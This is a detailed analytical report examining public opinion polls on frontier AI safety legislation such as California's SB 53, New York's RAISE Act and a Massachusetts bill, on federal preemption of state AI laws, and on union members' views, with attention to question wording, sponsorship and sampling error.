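The same survey does give Democratic figures for two parts of SB 53. It found that 86% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans supported protecting whistleblowers at technology companies who report illegal uses of AI, with Democrats more likely to support it strongly (71% against 56%). SB 53 also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, which the question didn't cover. The other part is CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for AI research, which 56% of Democrats and 45% of all adults supported. More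 Republicans opposed it than supported it. Because Democrats' support for the two parts differed by 30 points, neither figure is a good measure of their support for the whole law.

These figures are for adults, many of whom don't vote. On whistleblowers, support was 83% among registered voters and 60% among other adults, so surveys of adults may understate support among voters. Klaus and colleagues published on 9 October, ten days after Newsom signed SB 53, so the published results couldn't have influenced his decision.

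The Tech Oversight Project's 2026 survey in Representative Obernolte's California district came closer to asking about SB 53 itself, because it covered weakening the state's AI laws on catastrophic risk, of which SB 53 is the main one. Fifty-six percent of likely voters opposed what the group called Obernolte's efforts to weaken those laws. The district had elected a Republican, so Democrats were probably more opposed than that, but the release doesn't show how much more. People also tend to defend existing rules, so some who opposed weakening SB 53 in 2026 might not have asked for the law in 2025.

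### General support and a transparency law

TechEquity, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, commissioned Lake Research Partners and two other firms to survey 1,400 California adults online between 29 April and 8 May 2025. TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025) reports that 70% said strong laws were needed to make AI fair and that voluntary rules didn't go far enough. This survey question is the closest in the report to SB 53, but the report gives no separate figure for Democrats.

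The 70% are not necessarily supporters of SB 53, because the law doesn't closely match what they said. As Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out, SB 53 lets each company write its own safety policy but requires the company to follow it. A voter who thinks companies can't be trusted to set their own rules could reasonably call that too weak, while a voter who dislikes regulation might accept it because publishing a document costs little. If asked about "strong laws", the first voter would be in favour and the second against, but their positions on SB 53 itself might well be the reverse.

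People also have different harms in mind when they ask for AI rules. In TechEquity's survey, 64% were concerned about deepfakes, 59% about disinformation and 58% about privacy, but only 34% about AI taking control of nuclear weapons. Klaus and colleagues similarly found that 72% named privacy among their greatest concerns, while 38% named chemical, biological or radiological weapons. SB 53 doesn't address deepfakes or job losses from AI, so many of the Californians who wanted the government to act on AI presumably had some other law in mind.

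Respondents who ranked other concerns above catastrophe may still have cared about it. In the Carnegie survey, 56% named loss of human control over AI among their greatest concerns, more than the 49% who named job losses. People can also support a law against a danger that isn't their top concern, as most do with building codes. The rankings show why a general question is a poor measure of support for SB 53, but they are not evidence of opposition to it.

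UC Berkeley's Citrin Center and Possibility Lab surveyed 1,445 registered California voters between 28 July and 12 August 2025, and separately surveyed 512 policy insiders, all subscribers to a professional political news service. A news story on the results, *California Republicans trust tech companies as much as Trump on AI* (2025), reports no question about SB 53 to either group. The closest question it reports is whether voters trusted American technology companies to make good policy decisions about how AI should be developed and regulated. Among Democrats, 43% did, compared with 58% of Republicans.

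That 43% is high for a party whose voters supposedly wanted AI companies under control, and 49% of Democrats also felt positive about AI despite its drawbacks. But it is hard to infer a view on SB 53 from this, because a Democrat who trusts the companies might find a disclosure law harmless or pointless, and one who doesn't might see it as a way to monitor them or as too lenient. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to trust the state government or their own party with AI, which at least suggests they were open to a California law. Among all voters, however, no more than half trusted either party or either level of government.

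### A similar bill in Massachusetts

The best evidence on how voters react to a transparency law comes from Massachusetts. In July 2026 the state's Senate was about to debate an economic development bill that included duties for large AI developers, much like those in SB 53. MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,264 registered voters by phone, text and online between 23 June and 1 July, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. This was another poll sponsored by the supporters' side, but the sponsor, Anthropic, is a company the rules would cover. Anthropic has long favoured more government oversight than many of its competitors, according to the Boston public broadcaster GBH. It also already publishes a safety policy, so a law of this kind would probably require less of it than of a company that doesn't.

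The question described a proposal to make the largest AI companies assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the attorney general, and face penalties for failing to comply. It listed chemical, biological and nuclear harms, large cyberattacks, and events causing mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Support was 75%, with 13% opposed. The next question left out the penalties and described safety plans and incident reports as already required in New York and California. On that question, 79% wanted similar requirements in Massachusetts. This was the closest any of these polls came to asking about SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, though neither law applies in Massachusetts.

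The poll's design led respondents towards supporting the bill. Shortly before the question about it, they had rated how likely AI was to cause the same kinds of disaster "without regulations and legal safeguards", and 82% had said it was likely. They heard no argument against the bill. In California two years earlier, support was 15 to 20 points higher on one-sided questions than on questions that included the opponents' case. Subtracting that much would leave support in Massachusetts at 55% to 60%.

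Voters' support varied by provision. The bill's fund for AI companies and research had 50% support and 31% opposition. The safety rules had much more support when asked about individually: 88% wanted whistleblower protections, 86% public explanations of how companies handle major risks, 86% incident reports within 15 days, and 77% penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The reporting deadline and maximum penalty are the same as in SB 53. Support for the whole package was close to support for the penalties, its least popular safety rule, so voters who disliked one part may have rated the whole package lower.

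*How Massachusetts Sees AI* (Koczela 2026) gives average support for the nine safety rules by party. On average, 75% of Democrats strongly supported each rule, compared with 71% of independents and 56% of Republicans. (GBH reported 56% as the average for all respondents, but the correct figure is 68%.) Strong support is probably the better measure here, since agreement bias seems more likely to produce "somewhat" answers. This is fairly good evidence that Massachusetts Democrats liked the contents of a transparency law when they heard only what it would do. The finding may not hold for California Democrats in 2025, because the two electorates differ and the public had another year of AI news before the Massachusetts poll.

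Only 13% of Massachusetts respondents had heard a great deal or a fair amount about the legislature's efforts on AI safety, and 34% had heard nothing at all. Even so, they preferred by 66% to 21% that Massachusetts take a leading role rather than wait for the federal government. Of those who preferred to wait, 43% said the state should pass its own rules if the federal government did not act, bringing total support for eventual state action to about 75%.

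## National polls on blocking state AI laws

In 2025 polls, most Americans opposed blocking states from regulating AI, including at least 65% of Kamala Harris voters. Asked to choose between one national AI policy and fifty state ones, about seven in ten voters chose the national policy, with Democrats supporting it at nearly the same rate as Republicans. Opponents of preemption paid for the polls about blocking the states, and a technology industry group paid for those about a national policy. The two results are compatible because the moratorium then before Congress would have blocked state laws without replacing them with national rules.

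### A ban with nothing in its place

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that studies marriage and family life and opposes preemption, posed the plainest question. On 18 June 2025, two weeks before the Senate removed the moratorium, YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported or opposed legislation in Congress to "block states from regulating AI for ten years". *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55% opposed it, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. The most common answer was strong opposition, at 36%, while 7% were strongly in favour. Harris voters opposed the legislation by 65% to 14%, and Trump voters by 44% to 23%.

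The question contained no arguments. A supporter of the moratorium could fairly object that "block" sounds hostile and that respondents never heard the reason for the ban, which was to spare companies fifty sets of rules. But agreement bias, which inflated support for SB 1047 in one-sided polls, is unlikely to explain the opposition, because agreeing with this question meant supporting the moratorium.

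The Institute asked only about the House's version of the ban. By June, the Senate's version let states keep regulating AI if they gave up certain federal money for broadband and AI.

*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reports a national survey from April 2025 in which 58% agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The researchers had no side in the dispute, but they didn't ask about preemption. They found that party made no significant difference once they adjusted for traits such as age, income and ideology, though adjusting for ideology removes much of what separates the parties. They say the Senate's 99 to 1 vote was in line with public opinion. That is plausible, but someone who wanted strict federal rules and no state rules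 would also have agreed with the survey's statement. The survey helps explain why Democrats disliked a ban that left no rules, but it can't show how many of them did.

### A ban inside another bill

Both attempts to pass a ban on state AI laws in 2025 attached it to a larger bill. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of media and technology, had already led 77 organisations in opposing the ban in the budget bill when it published a poll on it. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% of the 1,022 voters surveyed by Echelon Insights opposed putting a ten-year ban into that bill. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. The release gives no figure for Democrats, but if Republicans made up two-fifths of the sample, about 65% of Democrats and independents combined must have opposed it.

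When the same voters heard the sponsor's case, that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", 81% agreed. The 59% who opposed the ban on the direct question is a better estimate of opposition, because that question did not include the sponsor's argument.

Much of the survey was about children. It found that 93% of respondents were concerned about children seeing sexualised AI content, and 70% said Congress should not stop states from making AI laws because that could weaken protections for children and teenagers. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act deals with these harms. Voters who opposed the ban may have been defending child safety laws, and might not have minded losing a law on catastrophic risk.

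In November, when House Republican leaders wanted to use the defence bill to block state AI laws, the Institute for Family Studies ran another poll with YouGov. The Institute's *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reports that 57% were opposed and 19% in favour. Harris voters were opposed by 70% to 14% and Trump voters by 43% to 25%. According to the Institute's article on the poll, the question asked about using a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". The article also claims that majorities "across parties" rejected the idea, but only a plurality of Trump voters did.

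Attaching the ban to another bill seems to have made little difference to opinion. Opposition was 55% when the Institute asked about a ban alone and 57% when it asked about one in the defence bill. Trump voters opposed the ban alone by 21 points, close to the 19 points by which Republicans opposed it in the budget bill. But the November question also left out the ten-year limit, and the two changes could have cancelled each other out.

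### One national policy or fifty state policies

TechNet, a network of technology executives that wants a single national policy, hired Morning Consult to survey 2,065 registered voters online on 3 and 4 June 2025. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) required respondents to choose between "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", with no "don't know" option. Respondents chose the national policy by 71% to 29%. After further questions, most of which contained arguments for a national policy, they chose it by 76% to 24%. TechNet says the parties did not differ by more than the margin of error.

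Morning Consult repeated the question with 1,978 registered voters between 22 and 24 November, in the same week as the fight over the defence bill. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) again shows 71% for a national policy at first, and 75% after the arguments. The party figures for that second answer are in TechNet's *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025): 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans. (TechNet calls them "registered" Democrats and Republicans, but Morning Consult sorted people by the party they identified with.)

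In November, 70% of Harris voters opposed blocking state AI laws, but only 28% of Democrats in TechNet's poll chose state policies over a national one. Harris voters were 27 points more likely than Trump voters to oppose the ban, while Democrats were only four points more likely than Republicans to choose state policies. TechNet's poll required everyone to pick an answer, so the 28% includes Democrats with no real opinion, and a "don't know" option would probably have lowered it.

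The 72% figure for Democrats doesn't measure support for preemption, because TechNet's question didn't mention states losing any power. It also didn't mention safety rules, and "development policy" could mean a plan to promote AI as easily as a plan to regulate it. Many respondents probably assumed that the states would keep a role. In both surveys, 70% agreed that national standards would be crucial for companies working in several states and would still let each state deal with its own residents' concerns. That statement combines two claims, so some people may have agreed because of the first alone.

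TechNet also primed respondents before the first choice by asking how concerned they were that China could be winning the AI race and whether they agreed that a single national standard was important. The much longer series of arguments that followed moved opinion by only four or five points, and one of those later questions mentioned the view that federal regulation is too slow and states should lead. The few earlier questions therefore probably don't account for the 42-point lead. Most of it must come from the choice itself, which pits one policy against fifty.

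The November survey question closest to the disputed laws had two versions. TechNet asked half the sample whether individual states should be unable to control the development of AI products for the rest of the country, and 64% agreed while 17% disagreed. The other half were asked about "large states like California or Texas", and 60% agreed while 23% disagreed. Naming California, whose frontier law was a main target of preemption, made voters slightly more willing to let a state act. Both versions describe state laws as control over the rest of the country, which is the industry's view.

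TechNet's summary of another result is misleading. TechNet reports that 68% of voters thought state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but those voters had agreed with a statement about "national security standards", which few people would want local governments to set. In June, 69% of Democrats had agreed with the same statement.

Each side of the preemption debate leaves out the other's polls. In April 2026 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, which opposes preemption, published a round-up of AI polls titled *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*. It cites the Common Sense Media and Institute for Family Studies results as proof that Americans reject preemption and omits TechNet's. TechNet's June press release likewise mentions only its own poll, although Common Sense Media had published a contrary one the week before.

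### Democrats who gave both answers

In November 2025, 70% of Harris voters opposed the ban and 72% of Democrats preferred a national policy. If the two groups were identical, at least 42% would have held both views, because the figures add up to 42 points more than 100%. The groups differ somewhat, but they overlap enough to suggest that holding both views was common.

AIPI, the pro-regulation think tank that polled on SB 1047, later asked 1,007 likely voters whether states should be allowed to regulate AI (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026). It surveyed them through web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Among Democrats, 54% said states should be allowed to regulate AI "until Congress passes federal legislation", 19% said states should be allowed to set their own rules, 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI at all, and 11% were unsure.

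Either side could quote that result. The first two groups together made up 73% of Democrats, and both wanted states to be free to regulate while Congress had not acted, clearly rejecting the 2025 moratorium. But only 19% of Democrats chose the answer that put no limit on state power. The other 54% appear willing to let a federal law take over.

| Poll | What respondents judged | All voters | Democrats or Harris voters |
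|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Ten-year ban in the budget bill | 59% oppose | Not given |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Ten-year ban alone | 55% oppose, 18% support | Harris voters: 65% oppose, 14% support |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Ban in the defence bill | 57% oppose, 19% support | Harris voters: 70% oppose, 14% support |
| TechNet, November 2025, after arguments | One national policy or fifty state policies | 75% national, 25% states | Democrats: 72% national |
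| AIPI, June 2026 | State power with no limit, until Congress acts, or not at all | 20% no limit, 50% until Congress acts, 16% not at all | Democrats: 19% no limit, 54% until Congress acts, 16% not at all |

The 54% is a rough estimate, because the margin of error for Democrats is about seven points after allowing for AIPI's weighting. Some of those who chose the compromise probably had no firm view. AIPI also didn't say what the federal law would contain, so Democrats could have chosen that answer expecting Congress to pass rules at least as strict as California's, or expecting that states could still go further than the federal law. The answer therefore doesn't show whether they would accept a federal ceiling or only a floor, which is what Congress was arguing about in 2026.

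Other answers suggest that many Democrats who like the idea of a national AI policy would not support one that required little of AI companies. In AIPI's survey, Democrats preferred mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models to no new regulation by 82% to 7%. Seven months earlier, 78% of Democrats did not trust AI companies to give safety enough priority, according to Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025).

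Democrats' support for federal AI testing may also depend on who would run it. Democrats polled by AIPI supported a bill in Congress to make companies test their most powerful systems by 72% to 15%, almost the same as Republicans. They supported the testing that the federal government was already doing with AI companies under Trump by only 56% to 28%, compared with 65% to 18% among Republicans. The questions also differ in that companies run the tests in one and the government runs them in the other. Still, Democrats usually favor regulation more than Republicans do, and distrust of the administration is the most likely reason they favored this testing less.

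TechNet's November survey had a similar result among voters as a whole, with 49% wanting Congress to decide on AI laws and 17% wanting the president to. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws less than three weeks later. But in Common Sense Media's poll, according to Public Citizen, 53% of voters trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress to regulate AI appropriately.

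Many voters want both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Common Sense Media found that 73% chose this answer, which TechNet did not offer. Fox News, which has no obvious stake in the bills, asked about each level of government separately in a poll of 1,002 registered voters between 15 and 18 May 2026. Its pollsters drew the sample at random from a national voter file, a sounder method than a web panel. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 51% thought the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, 39% thought state governments should, and 54%, the highest share, thought the technology industry should.

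She gives no party breakdown for those answers, but reports that 83% of Democrats put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) similarly reports that eight in ten voters in the previous Fox News poll on the subject favoured a careful approach, but that there was little agreement on who should regulate. Voters seem much surer that they want AI regulated than about which government should do it.

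### The poll in Trahan's district

Public Policy Polling surveyed 637 likely voters in Democrat Lori Trahan's Massachusetts district in May 2026. The Tech Oversight Project commissioned the poll and opposed the Great American AI Act, Trahan's draft bill with Jay Obernolte. Of those surveyed, 63% opposed what The Tech Oversight Project called Trahan's efforts to weaken existing laws on catastrophic risk, and 58% said they would be less likely to support a congressional candidate who backed weakening them.

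They cared more about chatbots, with 71% opposed to her supposed efforts to weaken the state's chatbot laws and 66% less likely to support a candidate who wanted to water down such protections. In Obernolte's Republican-held California district, opposition differed less between the two issues, with 56% against weakening the catastrophic risk laws and 58% against weakening the chatbot laws. But the chatbot laws still mattered more to people's votes there. 53% would be less likely to support a candidate who wanted to weaken them, compared with 43% for the catastrophic risk laws.

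The chatbot questions rested on the sponsor's reading of the bill. The Tech Oversight Project argued that a freeze on state laws about the *development* of AI models would let companies challenge chatbot and child safety laws in court by claiming that those laws also regulate development. That could well have happened, and the 203 state lawmakers who signed the letter against the freeze had a similar worry. But respondents who heard that Trahan was trying to weaken chatbot laws would have taken this as a description of her aims, not a prediction about lawsuits. Her narrower July bill, the FRONTIER Act, still overrode state laws on catastrophic risk but left child safety to the states, dropping the part of her supposed plan that her constituents disliked most.

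The laws at stake in the catastrophic risk question were those of other states, chiefly California and New York, because Massachusetts had no frontier AI law to weaken. Some respondents may have thought they were defending a law that protected them. Others may have disliked weakening safety laws anywhere, which would make the result more meaningful.

The release gives no figures by party, so the views of Democrats in Trahan's district are uncertain. Democrats nationally were more hostile to a ban than other voters, so her Democratic constituents were probably above 63%. But her name could have drawn some of them toward her position, as Nancy Pelosi's may have done on SB 1047. The Tech Oversight Project also asked a question that could have turned respondents against her, about her backing policies favoured by the technology executives "funding President Trump's ballroom and campaign". That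 is a severe charge in a Democratic district, but only 51% said it gave them serious concerns. The release doesn't give the order of the questions, so it is unclear whether this one affected answers to the others.

### Whether Democrats' opposition changed

Two sponsors each asked nearly the same question in June and again in November 2025. In the Institute for Family Studies polls, opposition among Harris voters rose from 65% to 70%, while support stayed at 14%. The Institute's later brief, *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026), gives a sample of 1,000 for each poll, but the June release gives 763. If nearly half of each sample had voted for Harris, the margin of error on the change is six or seven points, depending on which figure is right. The five-point rise could be due to chance or to new wording about a military spending bill.

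TechNet kept the same wording and got the same result, with 71% supporting a national policy before considering the arguments. After considering them, 72% of Democrats supported one in November. TechNet gave no separate June figure for Democrats but implied that it was close to the overall 76%. If so, the drop is within the margin of error. Democrats' opposition to a bare ban on state laws held steady through 2025, and their preference for a single national policy apparently did too.

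The 2026 polls can't extend either series because their questions were different. The closest is AIPI's June survey, where 14% of Harris voters said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, the same share that had supported a ban in both 2025 polls. But AIPI offered a compromise and the Institute had not, so some people who would have accepted a ban may have chosen the compromise. The Fox News question was about responsibility in general. The question in Trahan's district was about weakening laws, and that poll covered only one part of Massachusetts. None of these polls measured Democrats' views on replacing state frontier laws with federal ones of similar strength, as the FRONTIER Act proposed.

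## Union members and union households

Only one published poll on a frontier AI bill seems to give a figure for union households. In Economic Security Project Action's September 2024 national poll, 78% of union households supported SB 1047, the same share as among all voters. Nobody appears to have published union members' own views on any of the three state bills, or a union breakdown of opinion on federal preemption. The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from polls on other AI questions and from union leaders' positions.

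Sponsors with different aims published polls without separate results for union members or households. David Binder Research's 2024 memo on SB 1047, AIPI's crosstabs from July 2024 and Demand Progress's toplines from 2025 contain no union breakdown. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* compares parties, ages and income levels, and Common Sense Media stressed agreement between the parties when it announced its poll on the moratorium. The Tech Oversight Project gave no union figures for its two district polls, although labour groups had joined its appeal to Lori Trahan. Pollsters can identify union households with one extra question, so either these pollsters didn't ask it or the sponsors didn't publicise the answers.

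The 78% figure also warrants some caution, because respondents had read a one-sided description of the bill and union households probably accounted for only about 200 of the 1,136 interviews.

### How large a difference a poll could detect

Suppose a pollster interviews 800 voters, and 18% of them, or 144 people, live in union households. The margin of error is then 8.2 points for them and 3.8 points for the other 656. The margin on the difference between the two groups is √(8.2² + 3.8²), or about 9 points. Support in the two groups would therefore have to differ by more than 9 points to be statistically significant, and weighting would raise that threshold.

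The expected difference is much smaller. Union households probably have a higher share of Democrats than other households. *The Varied Voice of Labor* (Hertel-Fernandez, Kiefel and Yan, 2025), a Harvard study of the 2024 election, found that union members were about eight points more likely than non-union workers to report voting for Kamala Harris. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 71% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans supported SB 1047. If the Democratic share is 8 points higher in union households than in other households and the Republican share is 8 points lower, that difference would raise support by 0.08 × (71 − 44), or about 2 points. A poll would need around 14,000 interviews for a gap that small to reach the margin of error.

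The figure for New York may be even lower than 2 points. The Harvard study found that union members were 18 points more likely than other workers to vote for Harris in the Midwest and 9 points more likely in the South, but the difference was minimal in the more Democratic regions, especially the Northeast.

This arithmetic assumes that Democrats in union households think about AI like other Democrats, but they may not. Years of bargaining with an employer could make someone more suspicious of companies in general, and a construction job could make someone friendlier to the AI industry's building plans. A standard poll would detect such an effect only if it were large. The equal 78% figures for SB 1047 are consistent with union households not differing at all, and almost as consistent with a true gap of four or five points in either direction.

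### Union households in New York

The Siena Research Institute, a nonpartisan pollster at a college near Albany, reports results for union households in its statewide polls and has no side in the debate over AI bills. Siena College Research Institute (2025) surveyed 800 registered voters from 23 to 26 June 2025, just after the legislature had passed the RAISE Act. It asked about five bills awaiting Governor Hochul's decision, but the RAISE Act was not one of them.

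One of the five would have required state agencies to disclose when they use AI. Union households supported it slightly more than other households, but the difference was within sampling error. Disclosure by state agencies is also very different from safety rules for AI developers. A voter could support it without having any view on AI and biological weapons.

Another of the five is arguably closer to the RAISE Act, though it doesn't mention AI. It would have expanded the attorney general's power to sue businesses over unfair or abusive practices, and union households were 12 points more favourable to it than other households. Party doesn't explain the gap, since in the same poll union households preferred Hochul to the Republican Mike Lawler by 44% to 23%, and other households by 44% to 24%. The RAISE Act also relied on the attorney general to take companies to court, so union households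 may have been unusually receptive to that part of it. This is a guess by analogy, though, and suing an AI developer over a safety protocol is a less familiar idea than suing a landlord or a lender over a hidden fee.

The clearest result for union households on anything connected with AI comes from Siena Research Institute (2026), which surveyed 1,120 voters from 17 to 23 June 2026 about measures the legislature had just passed. One was a one-year moratorium on new permits for large data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Fifty-eight percent of union households thought the moratorium would be good for New York, compared with 42% of other households. Siena Research Institute (2025), a poll of 813 voters in August 2025, included no questions about AI.

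| Poll | Question | Union households in favour | Other households in favour | Gap needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Security Project Action, September 2024, national | SB 1047 | 78% | 78% (all voters) | About 6 points |
| Siena, June 2025 | State agencies must disclose their use of AI | 80% | 75% | About 8 points |
| Siena, June 2025 | Attorney general may sue over unfair business practices | 73% | 61% | About 9 points |
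| Siena, August 2025 | A new nuclear power plant | 57% | 46% | About 9 points |
| Siena, June 2026 | One-year moratorium on data-centre permits | 58% | 42% | About 8 points |

The last column allows for weighting in Siena's polls, and for the national poll it assumes that 18% of respondents lived in union households. Siena asks dozens of questions a year, so a few gaps of 11 or 12 points could occur by chance. The 16-point gap on the data-centre moratorium is harder to attribute to chance. Siena asked about seven measures in June 2026, and on the other six, union households differed from other households by at most 8 points. Party cannot explain the gap either, since Democrats were only 13 points more favourable to the moratorium than Republicans.

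Opposition was nearly the same in both groups, at 20% in union households and 21% elsewhere, but 36% of people in other households placed themselves in the middle or didn't know, compared with 22% in union households. This may be because unions talked to their members about data centres, but income could also explain part of the difference. Support for the moratorium rose from 39% among people in households earning under $50,000 to 54% among those earning over $100,000, and union jobs often pay better than similar non-union ones.

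New York's union households support a nuclear plant, so they probably don't just dislike large construction projects. But support for a pause on data centres is still weak evidence of support for a frontier AI bill. Many people object to data centres because they fear higher electricity prices, which neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 would affect. Someone could support the moratorium for that reason without caring whether OpenAI publishes a safety plan.

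### The AFL-CIO's poll

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, was in the best position to fill the gap. In spring 2026 it worked with David Binder Research, the firm behind the first SB 1047 poll, on a survey about AI at work. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* reports that the firm interviewed 1,164 registered voters in mid-April, including an oversample of 364 unionists, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Other coverage gives 1,588 respondents, but the margin fits the smaller number. In an oversample, the pollster interviews more people from a small group than its share of the population, then gives each of them less weight in the total. The margin for the 364 unionists would be about 5 points before weighting, small enough to detect a moderate difference from other voters.

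The AFL-CIO's press release, *Over 9 in 10 Favor Pro-Worker AI Agenda*, contains only one result for union households. They saw AI about equally as an issue of privacy (+62) and of freedom (+61), while independents scored +61 on privacy and only +22 on freedom. The release doesn't define these scores, which are presumably the share of people who found each way of talking about AI persuasive minus the share who didn't. The result could help a campaigner choose a slogan, but it doesn't show which laws union households want.

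Neither the release nor People's World mentions a question about state AI laws, federal preemption or catastrophic risk. The questions they describe are about employers. Ninety-five percent of all respondents wanted a human to make the final decision on any issue affecting an individual worker, 94% wanted employers to tell workers when AI monitors them, and 92% wanted "advance guardrails" against misuse of AI in the workplace. With support this high, union households can't differ much from other respondents. Agreement bias probably accounts for some of the support.

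The wording mattered here, as it had for SB 1047. In the Binder survey, 85% wanted to ensure that workers have a say in the design of technology for their jobs. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports a separate survey for the AFL-CIO by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, in which 72% of voters wanted workers to have a voice in how employers introduce AI. The federation's release draws on both surveys without always distinguishing between them.

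The release also claims that working people "overwhelmingly trust unions" on AI. People's World, which is sympathetic to unions, reports that 38% of voters gave unions a positive score and 12% a negative one. The positive share is well above the Democratic Party's 17%, but still a minority. *Polling shows massive support for workers-first AI protections* (2026), a reprint of the release on the labour news site The Stand, opens by attributing the results to "workers surveyed", but the sample was registered voters, some of whom must have been retired or out of work.

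### Working-class voters are a different group

Another 2026 poll surveyed 2,511 working-class registered voters, but it is not a substitute for a survey of union members. Working Families Power, an advocacy group allied with the left-wing Working Families Party, conducted it with the Justice Research Fund, and The New Republic reported on it. The pollsters defined class by family income, education, type of work, home ownership and whether someone had savings to fall back on after losing a job. That is more careful than most polls, many of which count everyone without a college degree as working class.

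The sample wasn't defined by union membership, and it overlaps only partly with union members. It could exclude a unionized teacher who owns her house and would include a warehouse worker with no union and no savings. The published results don't separate union members from non-members.

The results mostly concern jobs. Seventy-three percent were concerned that AI would cause job losses in the United States, and 62% worried about their own job, their household's income or the jobs of people close to them. At least 80% wanted government support for retraining people who lose work to AI. Sixty percent wanted a pause on data-centre construction to study its effects, close to the share of Siena's union households who welcomed New York's moratorium. None of the reported questions covered safety rules for frontier models or preemption. People who fear for their jobs may well want any law that slows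 AI companies down, but they could also see a law about catastrophic risk as a distraction from job losses.

### What union leaders supported

Union leaders took clear positions while pollsters ignored their members. SEIU California, which represents workers such as nurses, janitors and home carers, endorsed SB 1047. So did SAG-AFTRA, the union of film, television and radio performers, and more than a hundred of its members joined the campaign for the bill. Dean Ball, the critic who helped write AIPI's September 2024 poll, objected that these actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some dismissed it, and that they supported the bill because they disliked AI in general. If Ball was right, the endorsement is weak evidence about SB 1047's contents, though a legislator counting allies had no reason to care why the actors supported the bill. A hundred volunteers also can't represent the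 union's other members.

The AFL-CIO opposed both of the 2025 attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws. Calemine (2025), its director of government affairs, wrote to senators on 30 June, the day before they removed the moratorium from the budget bill. He also urged them to reject a compromise by Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz that would have cut the ban from ten years to five. He considered the compromise worse because it could also have stopped people from suing under common law, which is made by judges rather than legislatures, whenever a lawsuit placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on a technology company. Victims of fraud or negligence involving AI might then have had no remedy, even in a state without any AI law.

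When House Republicans turned to the defence bill that autumn, the federation's president, Liz Shuler, wrote to every representative on behalf of 64 unions with nearly 15 million workers. She argued that preemption was out of step with the demands of workers and the public (AFL-CIO, 2025). As evidence, she cited a Gallup poll in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The poll covered adults in general, not just union members, and the result she cited doesn't distinguish state rules from federal ones. The federation probably didn't have a survey of union members on preemption, since that would have supported her case better.

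Both letters are mainly about AI at work and in everyday life. Calemine cites fraud, invasions of privacy and negligence, and Shuler cites job losses, discrimination and employers' use of AI to undermine workers' rights. Neither mentions SB 53, the RAISE Act or the catastrophes those laws address. In 2026 the federation's Tech Institute joined another letter against preemption, again chiefly to protect workers, along with the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies pay and working conditions, and more than 40 labour and civil rights organisations. Union leaders have therefore firmly opposed a general ban on state AI laws, but it's less clear how hard they would fight a narrower bill that overrode only state rules on catastrophic risk and kept state laws on discrimination and workplace monitoring.

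Data centres are the only specific issue on which the views of union leaders and union households can be compared. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026), published three days before Siena began its June poll, reported that unions saw opportunities for their members to build data centres and other AI projects. In the Siena poll, most people in New York's union households nonetheless supported a one-year halt to new data centre permits. Members may still agree with their own leaders, since a carpenters' union can want the work while a teachers' union worries about electricity prices, and Siena grouped both kinds of household together. Even so, a politician who relied on a building trades leader for labour's view could have misjudged most union households.

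### How members vote and what their unions tell them

For the Harvard study, YouGov surveyed 1,634 union members and 1,366 non-union workers between 24 January and 12 February 2025. Among members, 56% said they had voted for Harris and 32% for Trump, compared with 48% and 36% of non-union workers. Only 8% of members said they had not voted, which is implausibly low, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the percentages.

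Harris's share varied by union, from 77% among members of the National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, to 33% among the Teamsters, who drive trucks and work in warehouses. The Teamsters figure comes from only 72 people and could be off by 12 points, but the gap would still be large. Among members of SEIU, whose California branch endorsed SB 1047, 57% voted for Harris and 27% for Trump. Even a progressive union's members are therefore not a bloc of Democrats, though these figures are national and SEIU's Californian members may be more Democratic.

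Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also asked what members had heard from their unions. Nearly 80% received information about government at least once a year, though only about 13% got it every week or two. Requests to act were much rarer. In 2024, a presidential election year, 56% said that nobody from their local union had asked them to do anything political. Only 17% recalled being asked to contact a state official, the request a union would make if it wanted members to lobby on a state bill like SB 1047.

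The study describes just 12% of members as getting information about the economy from their union, but members were asked which source they trusted most. Many of the rest may hear from their union but trust a newspaper or a podcast more. Either way, a union leader's view would be one opinion among several for most members.

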